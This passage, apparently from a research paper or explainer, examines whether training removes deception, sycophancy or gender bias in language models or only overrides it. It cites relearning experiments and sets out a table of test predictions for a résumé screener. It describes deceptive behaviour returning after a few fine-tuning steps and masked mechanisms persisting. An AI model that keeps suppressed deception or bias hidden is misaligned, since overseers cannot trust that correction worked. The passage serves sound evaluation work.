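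A behaviour is harder to test than a set of facts, because it can't be split into independent parts. Fine-tuning on twenty examples of giving in to a user teaches a model to give in, whether or not it did so before. Tang and Khanna found a partial solution. Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive answers restored most of the deception that their training had removed, but the same steps were far less effective at producing false answers on questions where the original model had stayed honest. So the ten steps mostly restored an old behaviour. The control is imperfect, because the original model may have stayed honest on the questions where it was hardest to sway. But their probes support the same conclusion. The trained models still represented the pressure in the prompt and showed a shift in the opposite direction in the late layers, which is what an override would produce.

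Slow relearning can be misleading too. Tang and Khanna also trained a model against a simulated attacker by repeatedly taking 16 steps towards deception and then correcting the result. The model then withstood the ten-step attack, though it became somewhat worse at using the system prompt. Such a model resists the fine-tuning itself, so its slow relearning is not evidence that the old mechanism is gone. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on implanted knowledge may make a method look better than it is, because facts learned in an extra round of fine-tuning seemed more thoroughly removed than facts learned in pretraining. This may also apply to many experiments on feature penalties, including the one on sycophancy, because they concern habits that fine-tuning introduced.

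A fair relearning test of a penalised OLMo would compare three models with similarly low sycophancy: the penalised model, a copy trained on outputs until it gives in to users equally rarely, and the model from before DPO. Developers would fine-tune all three on the same sycophantic examples and count how many each needs before it gives in, say, 30% of the time. As an invented example, if the model from before DPO needed 1,000 examples, the output-trained copy 100 and the penalised model 900, the penalty would have made sycophancy harder to relearn than output training did. If the penalised model also needed only 100, that would suggest the penalty had changed the outputs but left the mechanism in place.

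### What each state predicts

No single test separates the four states, but the tests combined give different results for each. The table shows the pattern expected in each state for the screener, which favoured women before training and showed no gap on the developers' test résumés afterwards. These patterns hold if the developers split the model at the penalised layer, any override acts above that layer, and erasure left the readout unchanged. In the first row, an override can reverse the gap because it may read gender from a second copy in the activations. If the old route adds two points for women and the override subtracts two, removing the old route leaves women two points behind. The comparison model for the relearning test should encode gender but never have used it.

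| Test | Encoded but unused | Erased | Re-encoded | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the old gender feature with the midpoint value | No gap | No gap | No effect on any gap that new résumés reveal | Gap in favour of men, if the override reads gender elsewhere |
| Trained encoder with original readout | Gap returns | No gap | Little or no gap | Gap returns |
| Original encoder with trained readout | No gap | Gap returns | Little or no gap | No gap |
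| Force the old feature on, within its natural range | Little effect | Gap returns | Little effect | Gap returns, unless the override grows with the feature |
| New and adversarial résumés | No gap | No gap, unless other tokens still carry gender | Gap wherever the new code affects the score | Gap wherever the override fails |
| Relearning, against the comparison model | About as fast | As fast or slower | Much faster | Much faster |
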